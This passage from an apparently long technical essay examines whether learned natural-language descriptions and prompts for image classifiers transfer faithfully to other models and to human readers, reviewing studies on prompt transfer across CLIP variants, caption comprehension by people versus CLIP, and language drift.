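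They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score. They used nine networks to produce 720 such images, mixed these with 100 ordinary digits, and asked 30 people how likely it was that each image contained each digit. Many of the networks were nearly perfect on ordinary digits, yet pairs of them confidently assigned different digits to images that looked meaningless to people.

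The choice of images also changed which network seemed most like a person. A network that models how each digit is drawn matched people's answers best on the whole set, but networks trained only to assign labels matched them better on ordinary digits alone. No network predicted a person's answers as well as the average answer of the other people did.

The experiment used small networks and simple tasks, and didn't involve descriptions. For current interpreters, searching a large photo collection is probably easier than constructing images pixel by pixel. Users of commercial chat models can't usually access the internal information that the pixel method needs, and people can judge photographs more easily than noise. An image generator could also produce many candidates for both interpreters to score.

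Images found this way don't measure how often the interpreters disagree, because the search selected them for disagreement. Researchers should leave their labels out of the fidelity score and report how many images they searched. Thirty strong disagreements among 100 photographs are a serious problem, but thirty among 100,000 may not be. The images are more useful as clues to why the interpreters disagree. If most of them show grass, researchers can test its effect on a new set of photographs that includes the described feature with and without grass, and grass with and without the feature.

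### When familiar images do predict agreement

There is good evidence that agreement on familiar images can sometimes predict agreement on unfamiliar ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared pairs of neural networks on more than 20 changes of data. For many of these changes, agreement followed a simple pattern:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

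Here $A$ is the share of images on which two networks agree, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on how the data changes. For ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that imitates ImageNet, $a$ is 0.972 and $b$ is −0.274. Two networks that agree on 96% of ImageNet images should therefore agree on about 92% of ImageNetV2 images.

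The line fitted very well for six of the eight changes that Baek and colleagues describe in detail, and accuracy followed nearly the same line. It fitted badly for images of cancer tissue, where it explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, and for photographs from wildlife cameras, where it explained only 42%. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the pattern again among question-answering models that started from different language models. Its predictions for images were less consistent, with an average error of about 2% for one set of new photographs but 14% to 15% for distorted versions of ImageNet, even after leaving out distortions for which the pattern was weak.

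These results are a good reason not to assume that agreement always falls sharply on unfamiliar images. But familiar images still aren't enough to test a description, because researchers need images from the new collection to find $a$ and $b$, or to learn whether there is a line at all. The networks had also trained to give the same labels, whereas two interpreters may have learned a word from different data.

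A crossed probe set also deliberately separates features that usually occur together, such as stripes and grass, which adding fog or collecting new photographs does not. Two targets could both agree with the classifier on 96% of the images where stripes and grass go together. If only one of them reads "striped" as the source does, that one might agree on 96% of the remaining images and the other on 40%. No single line that predicts agreement on the second group from agreement on the first can fit both targets.

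### Images without a clear answer

One objection to unusual images is that the concept may not cover them. For example, English speakers may have no settled answer about whether a toy tiger, or a plain horse in the striped shadow of a fence, is "a striped animal". If so, a disagreement between two interpreters doesn't show that either has misread the words.

This applies to fewer images than one might expect. A boat in a bathroom is strange but still clearly a boat. Most people would also say that a patch of noise contains no 7, so a network that confidently labels it a 7 is making a mistake. Participants in Golan and colleagues' experiment could give a high probability to several digits or to none, so they did not have to choose a digit when they saw none.

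For the remaining cases, researchers can measure how far people agree. Several people read the description and label each image independently. If $k$ out of $n$ people say "yes", the share of pairs who agree is

$$\frac{k(k-1)+(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When ten people vote on an image, 80% of pairs agree if the vote is nine to one, and 44% agree if it is five to five. The researchers can call an image clear if at least nine of the ten agree and contested otherwise, provided they fix this rule before seeing the models' answers. A separate group should do the sorting, because if some of these people also serve as target interpreters, their agreement with the sorting will look too high.

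The results for clear and contested images should then appear separately, as in this invented example:

| | Images | Target's agreement with the classifier | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 120 | 95% | 97% |
| Contested | 80 | 60% | 58% |
| All | 200 | 81% | 81% |

The target does about as well as a person on both the clear and the contested images. Its overall fidelity is 81%, and the shortfall comes more from the description's vagueness on the contested images than from a peculiar reading by the target. If the target had scored 60% on the clear images, vagueness couldn't explain that score.

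Leaving out the contested images altogether would hide how vague the description is. If two interpreters disagree on 80 of 200 reasonable probe images, the description doesn't define the concept very well, even if both understand every word.

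## Giving the description to another model

Models are convenient target interpreters because they can label thousands of images in a few hours, and researchers can rerun the test whenever the classifier changes. But some models are so closely related to the source that their agreement means little. If two models learned "striped" from the same captioned photographs, both may have learned to look for grass instead of stripes.

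### Choosing target models

Training data probably matters most, because an interpreter learns from it what words refer to. OpenAI released several versions of CLIP, all trained on the same 400 million pairs of images and texts. RN50 uses a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, while ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Moving a description from RN50 to ViT-L/14 therefore changes the architecture but not the data.

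Models from different organisations can share training data too. In *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on a wide range of CLIP-style models, including OpenCLIP, which was trained on the web collection LAION-2B, and EVA-02-CLIP, which was trained on a mixture that included the same collection. Some models even share components. Wen, Jain and colleagues point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) that Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, uses the same text encoder as one of the OpenCLIP models. The two process a description with the same network, even though they look like very different interpreters.

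Giving the description to a different kind of model is a harder test, because a text that gets a high cosine similarity for some odd reason may be useless to a chat model or to an image generator that has to draw what it describes.

Experiments with text-only models show how much kinship can matter. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of five tokens that make a language model complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. They then gave the strings they had found on one model, BERT-base, to others:

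| Target | Strings from BERT-base | Strings searched on the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| T5-large | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| DistilBERT | 15.8% | 29.8% |

Switching from the source model to BERT-large, a bigger version of it, lowered the score by only 2.5 points. Switching to T5-large, which has a different design and different training data, lowered it by 9.7 points. DistilBERT doesn't fit this pattern, because it was trained on the same text as BERT-base but scored 14 points lower with the source's strings than with its own.

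DistilBERT's small size may be the reason. According to *RLPrompt* (2022), prompts learned on small language models worked as well or better on larger ones, but prompts learned on large models did much worse on small ones. A small target model may therefore fail because it is too weak for the task, rather than because it interprets the description differently.

A sensible set of targets would include a relative of the source model, a CLIP-style model trained on different data, and a chat model, all at least as capable as the source. Agreement between the source and its relative is weak evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean. Disagreement is more informative because it suggests that the description depends on the peculiarities of a single network.

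### Learned vectors and plain-language templates

CoOp, a method for adapting CLIP, produces an extreme case of a description that is meaningful to only one interpreter. It puts 16 learned vectors before the class name in place of the vectors for ordinary words. The learned vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody can read them, but researchers can still move them between some of OpenAI's CLIP models, including RN50 and ViT-B/32, because those models use vectors of the same length.

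*Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares CoOp with a search for templates in plain English. The search prompts ChatGPT with the 15 best and 15 worst templates so far and a request for a better one of fewer than 15 words. CLIP scores the new template on the labelled images, and the process repeats. One result for ImageNet was "An image of a {} with bright and natural lighting", with the class name in the gap.

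Both methods used RN50 as the source and 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. Liu and colleagues then moved the results to three other versions of CLIP and compared them with the plain template "a photo of a {}":

| Model | Plain template | ChatGPT's template | CoOp's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 (source) | 57.9% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| RN101 | 60.6% | 60.7% | 20.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 61.9% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
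| ViT-B/16 | 66.6% | 67.0% | 39.5% |

CoOp was the most accurate on RN50, the source model, but on RN101 it fell 40 points behind the plain template. ChatGPT's template avoided a similar collapse because it was in plain language, and it beat the plain template on every model. However, its lead shrank from 2.0 points on RN50 to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the others, so most of what the search had gained on RN50 didn't transfer.

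A readable template can also be odd. For photographs of cars, the search produced "A {} featuring a wide range of color options for easy selection". A single photograph of a car doesn't show a range of colours, so a person who took these words literally would reject the photograph.

### Optimised descriptions on other CLIP models

ChatGPT's templates mostly describe the style of the photographs. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (Han, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) optimises descriptions of the classes themselves, which is closer to what a language-bottleneck classifier does. GPT-4 writes 30 short descriptions for each class. In each of ten rounds, it produces four alternative sets by replacing half of the descriptions, then combines the best parts of those sets into a fifth. CLIP's accuracy on labelled images determines which set is kept. GPT-4 also receives information about which classes CLIP confuses,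 so it can write descriptions that separate them.

Han and colleagues ran the search on ViT-B/32 and then used the descriptions with three other versions of CLIP. The table gives the gain in percentage points over "A photo of a {class name}":

| | ViT-B/32 (source) | RN101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 19.5 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| ImageNet | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
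| Caltech (common objects) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Flowers102 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 |

The gain on EuroSAT shrank on every target, but there was little sign of a loss on the other three datasets. ViT-L/14 gained less on EuroSAT partly because it had fewer mistakes left to correct. It already got 52.9% right with the plain template, compared with 36.8% for the source, and the descriptions removed about 31% of the mistakes of both models. RN101 started at only 32.0%, yet the descriptions removed just 6% of its mistakes. It is also the only one of the four without a vision transformer, but it gained the most on Flowers102, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

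The stable gain on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks, because the search had added hardly any fit to the source model that could be lost in transfer. Descriptions that a language model wrote in one go, without feedback from CLIP, already reached 64.0% on the source model, and the search raised this only to 64.5%. The search mattered more on EuroSAT, where it added 6.6 points to the best unsearched descriptions. The transfer comparison uses only the plain template as a baseline, so it doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of longer text, and even random characters after a class name can raise accuracy.

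### Word strings from a gradient search

Being made of words doesn't guarantee that a text will transfer. PEZ, the search method of Wen and colleagues, produces real tokens but pays no attention to whether they make sense together. It starts from random tokens, represented as a list of vectors $P$. At each step it replaces every vector with that of the nearest token in the vocabulary, which gives $P'$, and measures the loss $L$ with those tokens. It then uses the gradient to adjust the original vectors:

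$$P \leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L(P')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size. One step often changes no token, but small steps add up until a vector lies closer to a different token. The result is the tokens nearest to $P$ at the end.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ with CLIP to find strings that matched a photograph, then gave the strings to Stable Diffusion 2. For a photograph of a campfire under the night sky, the string contained "campfire" and "milkyway" among fragments that aren't words. Longer strings always matched better under CLIP, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures stopped getting closer to the original. The strings had overfitted to the CLIP model used in the search, even though the generator used the same text encoder. The researchers could detect this because they measured similarity with another CLIP model that wasn't used in the search.

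Jin and colleagues adapted PEZ to classification by searching for 16 tokens to put before each class name. For pugs, the string began "hey darby pls violets kissestc accept liza any" and ended with "pug". They compared PEZ with the plain template and with their own method, Text Prompt Boosting, using 16 labelled images per class. These are the average accuracies on eleven datasets:

| | RN50 (source) | ViT-L/14 (target) |
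|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 56.0% | 71.1% |
| PEZ | 61.1% | 53.0% |
| Text Prompt Boosting | 70.3% | 78.5% |

The PEZ strings raised the source model's score by 5 points and lowered the target's by 18, although both models are versions of OpenAI's CLIP. Each string still contained the correct class name, so the extra tokens must have interfered with it. Anyone who looked only at the source model, RN50, would have thought PEZ had improved the prompts.

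How badly a description transfers depends on the target model, so studies that each test a single target can report very different results. With ViT-B/32 as the source, Jin and colleagues tried nine larger models from other organisations. PEZ did worse than the plain template on all nine, by 12 points on EVA-02-CLIP and by 29 on MetaCLIP2, which was trained on web data in more than 300 languages.

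### Boosting fluent sentences

Text Prompt Boosting chooses from a pool of existing text rather than writing new text, so its search can't turn up nonsense. The pool contains 80 standard templates, sentences that language models wrote for earlier studies (such as "beagles have large, floppy ears"), and combinations of the two.

Each round begins with the template that works best for all the classes. The method then goes through the classes one by one and adds the sentence that most reduces the weighted error on the labelled images,

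$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

where $\hat y(x_i)$ is the predicted class of image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the true class, and $w_i$ is the image's weight. A class's score is the average cosine between the image and all the class's sentences. The method can add a sentence several times to increase its influence. When no addition helps, it raises the weights of the images it got wrong, lowers the others, and starts a new round. After 50 rounds, or 30 for ImageNet, it adds up the class scores from all of them. Randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images keep the sentences from fitting the few examples too quickly.

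The gain over the plain template was 14.3 points on RN50 and 7.4 on ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/32 as the source, the gain was 12.6 points on the source itself and between 4.0 and 7.0 on the nine larger targets. Jin and colleagues also tried one transfer from a larger model to a smaller one, and the gain fell from 10.2 points to 7.0. The gains shrank in every case but never disappeared. As with EuroSAT, some shrinkage is inevitable when the target makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

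Jin and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer better if they stay close to fluent language. The result fits this but doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because Text Prompt Boosting averages many sentences per class while PEZ uses only one string. Rakotonirina and colleagues provide some independent support, since the strings that transferred best, among those whose wording they analysed, also had the highest proportion of real English words (86%).

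Fluent sentences can be useless as descriptions. In a small demonstration with beagles and basset hounds, the first round of Text Prompt Boosting chose sentences about floppy ears and short legs, which failed for a basset hound lying down with its legs hidden. The second round corrected this with a sentence about beagles enjoying company and playful behaviour. In the third, the sentences for both breeds said that the dogs like to follow scents. A person couldn't sort photographs by that, since it is true of both breeds and hardly visible in a still picture. The sentences helped CLIP anyway, perhaps because of associations between the words and certain kinds of photograph.

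Another experiment shows the danger of choosing a method by its score on the source. Jin and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of altered copies of each image, keeping the product of the two at 200. The targets were again the nine larger models, five of the size called ViT-L and four of the size called ViT-H:

| Rounds | Copies per image | ViT-B/32 (source) | Five ViT-L targets | Four ViT-H targets |
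|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 74.4% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 40 | 72.9% | 81.8% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 20 | 73.3% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 4 | 73.4% | 82.2% | 84.5% |

A single round gave the best result on the source model, ViT-B/32, but the worst average result for both groups of targets. A researcher who tuned the method on ViT-B/32 alone would therefore have picked the setting that transferred worst on average. The differences are only about a point, though, and EVA-02-CLIP did slightly better with one round than with fifty.

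### Accuracy, class names and chat models

All of these studies measured accuracy on the true labels instead of agreement with the source's labels. Text Prompt Boosting averaged 70.3% accuracy on RN50 and 78.5% on ViT-L/14, so the two models could have agreed on anywhere from 49% to 92% of the images. Researchers could calculate fidelity from the same experiments without new labelling if they had kept each model's prediction for each image.

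The prompts in these experiments also included class names, which may account for much of the transfer. ViT-L/14 classified 71.1% of the images correctly with little more than the class name in the prompt, so the sentences from Text Prompt Boosting added at most 7.4 points. A language-bottleneck classifier often has no class name to use, because the concept may be something like "a red circle above a green square".

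A class name can mislead a model. Flowers102 includes a plant called Prince of Wales feathers, and a language model given only the name described the prince's heraldic badge. Han and colleagues obtained correct descriptions after adding information about related classes and feedback from CLIP. But if the name stays in the prompt, a target model that already knows the plant may succeed without using the corrected description.

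Testing the name and the description separately would show what each contributes. Here is an invented result for a balanced set of beagles and other dogs:

| What the target receives | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Name and description | 92% |
| Name only | 90% |
| Description only | 61% |

The description by itself scores only 11 points above chance, even though the 92% looks like successful transfer. Researchers could remove the name by changing "beagles have large, floppy ears" to "a dog with large, floppy ears". The source would then also have to label the images using the new text.

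All the target models in these image-classification experiments were CLIP-style. Researchers can run a similar test on a chat model by putting the descriptions under neutral headings such as "Group A" and "Group B" and asking which group the image belongs to. They should shuffle the order for each image in case the model tends to pick the first option. This works best with one description per class. Text Prompt Boosting's output is less suitable because a chat model has no obvious way to average hundreds of sentences, some of them repeated, as CLIP does.

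### Image generators as interpreters

An image generator interprets a description by drawing it, not by labeling existing images, so the test has to run in the other direction. The generator draws several pictures from the description, and the source interpreter then labels them using the same words. If the source rejects many of them, the two probably interpret the description differently, or the generator failed to draw what it was asked for.

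Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, used a related method on descriptions of museum objects. Five vision-language models described 374 objects, and an image generator drew a picture from each description. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then had to name the culture the object came from, using the picture alone. As a control, it also had to name the culture from the original photographs.

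GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for 52.1% of the photographs and for 54.6% to 59.1% of the drawings, depending on which model had written the descriptions. So the drawings were, if anything, easier to identify by culture than the photographs, though for three of the five models the difference was small enough to be chance. Between 16% and 21% of the objects went from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, but these changes partly cancel out in the totals.

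Jiang and colleagues argue that the descriptions preserve an object's type but not the details that distinguish it from others of that type. In one description, for example, a painted figure faces the viewer, although readers thought it had its back turned. GPT-4.1-mini could almost never identify the specific object from the drawings, but this is weak evidence, because it identified only 0.8% of the objects from their photographs. GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the five models that wrote descriptions, and its descriptions led to the highest score on the full set. This may be a coincidence, but it is preferable for the describer and the judge to be unrelated.

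Generators tend to draw typical examples, which is a problem for testing a learned concept. Given "a striped animal", a generator may draw mostly zebras on grassland. A source that interprets the words as "on grass" would accept nearly all of these pictures, so the test would miss the misreading. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the generator for the same animal on sand, on snow and in a street, while still giving the source only the original description.

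Even then, the drawings can show that the source rejects things the generator draws as striped animals, but not that the source also accepts plain animals on grass, because the description wouldn't lead the generator to draw those. A generator therefore can't replace a target that labels a fixed probe set.

### Selecting a description on several interpreters

If a description found on one interpreter fails on others, an obvious remedy is to involve more interpreters in the search. With source interpreters $f_1,\dots,f_S$ and labelled support images $(x_j,y_j)$, the system can choose the description with the lowest average loss:

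$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_j L\big(f_s(x_j;w),y_j\big)$$

*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) applies a similar idea to learned vectors in language models. It argues that vectors learned on one model contain information about that model as well as the task. It therefore finds vectors for a new model by maximising their total similarity to the vectors from several source models.

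An average can hide a failure. Suppose one description gives accuracies of 100% and 70% on two interpreters, and another gives 84% on both. The average favours the first, by 85% to 84%. If the aim is a description that everyone reads alike, it makes more sense to minimise the worst loss:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\max_s\sum_j L\big(f_s(x_j;w),y_j\big)$$

The losses need to be on a comparable scale, or a model that is often confidently wrong will dominate both formulas. The researchers also have to decide whose labels count as the classifier's, for example by taking a majority vote or naming one interpreter in advance. Otherwise, a target has no defined labels to match.

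Rakotonirina and colleagues tried a simple version of selection, in which one model proposes candidate strings and another picks the best. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large picking, the strings averaged 27.4% accuracy on the 13 models that had played no part. On the same models, strings from BERT-base alone averaged 24.7%, and those from T5-large alone 16.9%. Using both models helped, but the result is still poor, since always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score about 27%.

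In another pair, T5-large proposed and GPT2-medium picked. Accuracy on the 13 uninvolved models was 15.1%, lower than with T5-large alone (17.6%) or GPT2-medium alone (18.2%), so adding an interpreter doesn't always improve transfer. These experiments used nonsense strings and text-only models, and the results might differ for fluent image descriptions.

The same results show why one interpreter has to be kept out of the selection. Strings selected with a mixture of BERT-base and T5-large scored 12.2 points higher on T5-large than strings selected with BERT-base alone. On the 13 models not used in the selection, they scored 2.8 points higher. Testing the strings only on T5-large would have greatly overestimated how well they transfer.

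A second interpreter may not give enough protection when the search is large. With ten support images, a candidate description whose labels amount to coin flips has a $1/2^{20}$ chance of fitting all ten under two independent interpreters. A search over a thousand such candidates will almost never find one that fits, but a search over a million has a 61% chance. A third independent interpreter using that description would still label only about half of the images correctly.

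With four interpreters, researchers can select a description using three and test it on the fourth, then repeat the search until each interpreter has been the test once. This shows how well the method tends to transfer, but each search may return a different description, and each description gets only one independent test. Closely related models should stay on the same side of the split. If ViT-B/32 helps select the description, a held-out ViT-L/14 will still have learned what words mean from the same data.

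## Giving the description to a person

Two models can share a misreading because they learned from similar captions. People learned the same words in other ways, and they are usually the ones who read a description to find out what a classifier does. Testing people costs more than testing another model, but people can fail to use text that a model uses successfully, even when it is ordinary English.

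### Captions that help CLIP but not people

In *Communication breakdown* (2022), Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues gave the same captions to people and to CLIP. They used ImageCoDe, a dataset in which a reader has to use a caption to pick the right image from ten similar ones. In the harder part, the ten images are frames from one video scene, and neighbouring frames can be almost identical.

Each of the 1,872 target frames had two captions. A person who could see all ten frames wrote one, trying to single out the target. The other came from ClipCap, a captioning system that turns CLIP's vector for an image into input for the language model GPT-2. ClipCap received only the target frame.

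CLIP chose the frame that best matched each caption. It was right for 27.9% of ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the human ones, where guessing would give 10%. Even a version of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to this task reached only 22.3% with human captions.

For the human test, Dessì and colleagues took the 522 frames that CLIP had found from ClipCap's captions and added 522 random ones that it had missed. Thirty-six people on an online work platform answered 58 questions each, which gave one answer per caption:

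| Who chose the frame | Captions by people | Captions by ClipCap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

Each reader did much better with the captions that the other could hardly use. This can't be just because ClipCap's captions were bad, since CLIP would then have done badly with them too, or just because CLIP was a weak reader, since it would then have done badly with both kinds.

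The human captions were about twice as long as ClipCap's and often mentioned small details, such as a backpack barely visible in the target frame. ClipCap's captions were vague and sometimes wrong. One reads "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it."

CLIP might have used such a caption to rule out frames from much earlier or later in the scene, and then guessed among the rest. To check this, Dessì and colleagues removed all the frames except the target and its two nearest neighbours. CLIP still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. So ClipCap's captions contain some information that CLIP can use to distinguish neighbouring frames. ClipCap also produced at least two different captions in 93.7% of the 678 cases where targets from the same scene were at most one frame apart. Nobody has yet worked out which words helped CLIP, or how.

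### How much of the gap comes from the set-up

Dessì and colleagues chose the frames so that CLIP would get exactly half of them right, so its 50.0% is not a finding. In the table, CLIP did 33.7 points better with ClipCap's captions than with human ones, but on the full set the gap was 10.5 points.

The selection could also have affected the human score. Let $a$ be people's accuracy on frames that CLIP found and $b$ their accuracy on frames that it missed. The table tells us that $(a+b)/2=12.8\%$. CLIP found 27.9% of the full set, so we would expect people to score

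$$0.279a+0.721b$$

on it. This is highest if $a=0$ and $b=25.6\%$, which gives 18.5%. CLIP's 27.9% is still well above that, so the selection exaggerates CLIP's lead but doesn't create it.

A more serious problem is that ClipCap and the CLIP reader both use CLIP's image encoder. Whatever the encoder detects in a frame can affect the caption and then help CLIP identify that frame. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check because it also tests captions from BLIP, which doesn't use CLIP's encoder. With CLIP as the reader, accuracy on ImageCoDe was 28.7% for ClipCap's captions, 24.0% for BLIP's and 22.3% for human captions. BLIP's lead over the human captions is small enough to be chance. The shared encoder may therefore explain most of CLIP's higher accuracy with machine captions, although BLIP differs from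 ClipCap in other ways.

The human captions also had an advantage with human readers because their writers had seen the other nine frames. People who saw only the target would probably have written less useful captions for this task. The same detailed style may have hurt CLIP. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) reports that CLIP found the right image from 15.6% of the human captions for video frames, but from 47.8% of those for ImageCoDe's still pictures, which differ more from one another.

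The task may exaggerate differences in meaning, because choosing among near-duplicate frames also measures sensitivity to tiny differences between them. Suppose all ten frames show a person with a water bottle. A human reader sees that the caption fits every frame and has to guess. CLIP can give a slightly higher score to the frame in which the bottle is most prominent, even though it identifies water bottles correctly. If the task were instead to decide whether each frame shows a person with a water bottle, the human and CLIP might both classify all ten as matches.

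The experiment shows that a model can extract information from fluent English that people can't. CLIP was right on 50.0% of ClipCap's captions and people on 12.8%, so CLIP and people must have chosen different frames for at least 37% of the captions. Dessì and colleagues tested only one pair of models on one collection, so we don't know how often this happens with other captioners and readers.

### A similar test with newer models

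There appears to be no published repeat of this experiment with current models. The closest is a study by Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*. A speaker and a listener stand in different parts of a simulated room that contains three balls. The speaker describes where one ball is, and the listener has to pick it out. Guessing would give 33%. These are the success rates when the balls were in random positions:

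| Descriptions by | People | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | Ferret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | 67.6% | 63.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 61.1% | 60.4% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2% | 50.9% | 44.7% | 59.1% |

Every listener in the table did best with descriptions by people, including GPT-4o, which did better with them than with its own. Groma, a model not shown in the table, was the only listener that did not. It found 66.5% of the balls from GPT-4o's descriptions and 64.3% from people's.

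These results count against the idea that models generally prefer machine-written text. They don't overturn the earlier finding, because the task is quite different. A speaker that confuses left and right misleads every listener, and the positions of three balls offer fewer opportunities for hidden cues than ten nearly identical frames. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both describing and understanding positions.

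### When describers drift away from English

In a language-bottleneck classifier, a description is chosen because it scores well with a machine reader, whereas ClipCap was not trained to help CLIP choose the right frame. Several experiments have trained a describer to score well with a machine reader and then checked how this affected its language.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used two translation models. One turned French captions into English, and the other turned that English into German. The training rewarded good German, regardless of the English. Both languages were measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, but the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one run, the first model started using "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct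 English contained "child", and the second model correctly produced the German word for child.

This is called *language drift*. A new meaning for "punk" doesn't lower the reward as long as both models use it, but it would mislead a person reading the English.

Adding a reward for fluent English raised the English score to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the texts that defined fluency. A fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning, and the score rose by another one to two points when Lee and colleagues also added a reward for matching each caption's photograph.

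Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a similar drop in the same translation game. The German score rose by 11.32 points while the English score fell by 10.2. In their remedy, a copy of the first model trains briefly on the game, and the original model then learns to imitate the copy's English for a limited number of steps. This cycle repeats many times. Regular patterns survive the short imitation phase better than odd ones, so with this method the German score rose by 12.6 points with no loss in the English score. When they stopped the cycle early and continued ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate again.

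Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested drift on people directly. In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to choose the right one. The speaker and a model listener trained together, and then people took the listener's place. On the difficult pairs of scenes, guessing would give 50%:

| How the speaker produces its messages | Model listener | People |
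|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Learns captioning and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Retrains a captioner on the game | 82% | 62% |
| Uses a captioner with no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Selects from a fixed captioner's sentences | 83% | 86% |

The model listener's score was a poor guide to how well people would do. The model listener scored almost perfectly with the invented code, which was useless to people. Selecting from a fixed captioner's sentences worked best for people, probably because training could change which sentence the speaker chose but not how it used words. Another selection method scored 92% with the model and 81% with people, so selection doesn't always prevent a gap.

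Private meanings can arise even if every sentence is true. Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker select from captions that people had written for the target scene. When they also let the speaker's and the listener's image networks learn from the game, the model listener's score rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes, so people had to guess, but the model listener chose correctly. It may have taken the sentence to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or perhaps that the scene had darker pixels.

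### When training with a model also helps people

*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) reported a more encouraging result in a similar game. People succeeded 81% of the time when the descriptions were chosen with the help of a model listener, compared with 69% for earlier methods.

The discriminative fine-tuning of Dessì and colleagues goes further by retraining the captioner itself. ClipCap writes a caption $c$ for an image $i$, and CLIP has to find that image among 100. If $m(c,i)$ is CLIP's matching score, the reward is

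$$R=\log\frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'}e^{m(c,i')}}$$

where the sum runs over all 100 images. The reward is high when the caption fits the target much better than it fits the others. CLIP itself never changes, and each step changes the captioner only slightly.

They tried this on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with the text that accompanied them. CLIP's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 94.4%. People then used 500 captions of each kind to find the described images, each among nine similar ones. They succeeded with 47.6% of the retrained captions, 36.2% of the original ClipCap captions, and 42.8% of the human ones.

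The improvement over the original captions is clearly larger than chance would explain. The lead over human captions is less certain, since the margin of error for two separate samples of 500 is about 6 points. The human captions were also easy to beat, because many made sense only on the web page they came from. One was "digital art selected for the #", and ClipCap had learned to write the same thing. After retraining, it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Across the collection, the retrained captions used many more colour words, which help both CLIP and people.

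Dessì and colleagues also tried the retrained captioner on ImageCoDe, where CLIP's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 36.2%, but they didn't give those captions to people. People had scored badly on ImageCoDe with ClipCap's earlier captions, so it would be a good place to check whether the improvement carries over to human readers.

Fried and colleagues use CLIP while the captioner is writing. At each word, they combine the captioner's preference with CLIP's estimate of how well the caption so far identifies the target:

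$$P(\text{word})\propto P_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{target}\mid\text{caption so far})^{\lambda}\;P_{\text{captioner}}(\text{word})^{1-\lambda}$$

A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to CLIP and less to fluency. Fried and colleagues used ALBEF, a model with a different design and different training data, to help choose $\lambda$, because CLIP might overrate captions tuned to it. People were 11% to 15% more accurate with the resulting captions than with those from earlier methods. When the researchers tuned those earlier methods for ALBEF's accuracy in the same way, the captions became so unnatural that they misled people.

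A recent alternative is to make the machine reader more like a person. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained describers with a model that predicts where people look in an image as they read each word. People's success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, while the average description length fell from 15.4 words to 4.0.

### What separates good training from drift

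One difference is whether the reader learns too. If a describer starts calling children punks, a reader that is still learning can adapt, and the new meaning becomes useful. With a frozen reader, the same change would normally lower the reward. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by replacing the learning reader with a frozen one trained on human captions. Three of four describers then did better with people, by 1 to 6 points, and one did 3 points worse. With about 400 human answers per describer, this is only modest evidence that freezing the reader helps.

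Freezing the reader doesn't by itself prevent nonsense strings, since the gradient searches that produced them also used a frozen CLIP. Discriminative fine-tuning avoided them, probably because it began with a fluent captioner and changed it slowly. Selecting from existing sentences restricts the text even more.

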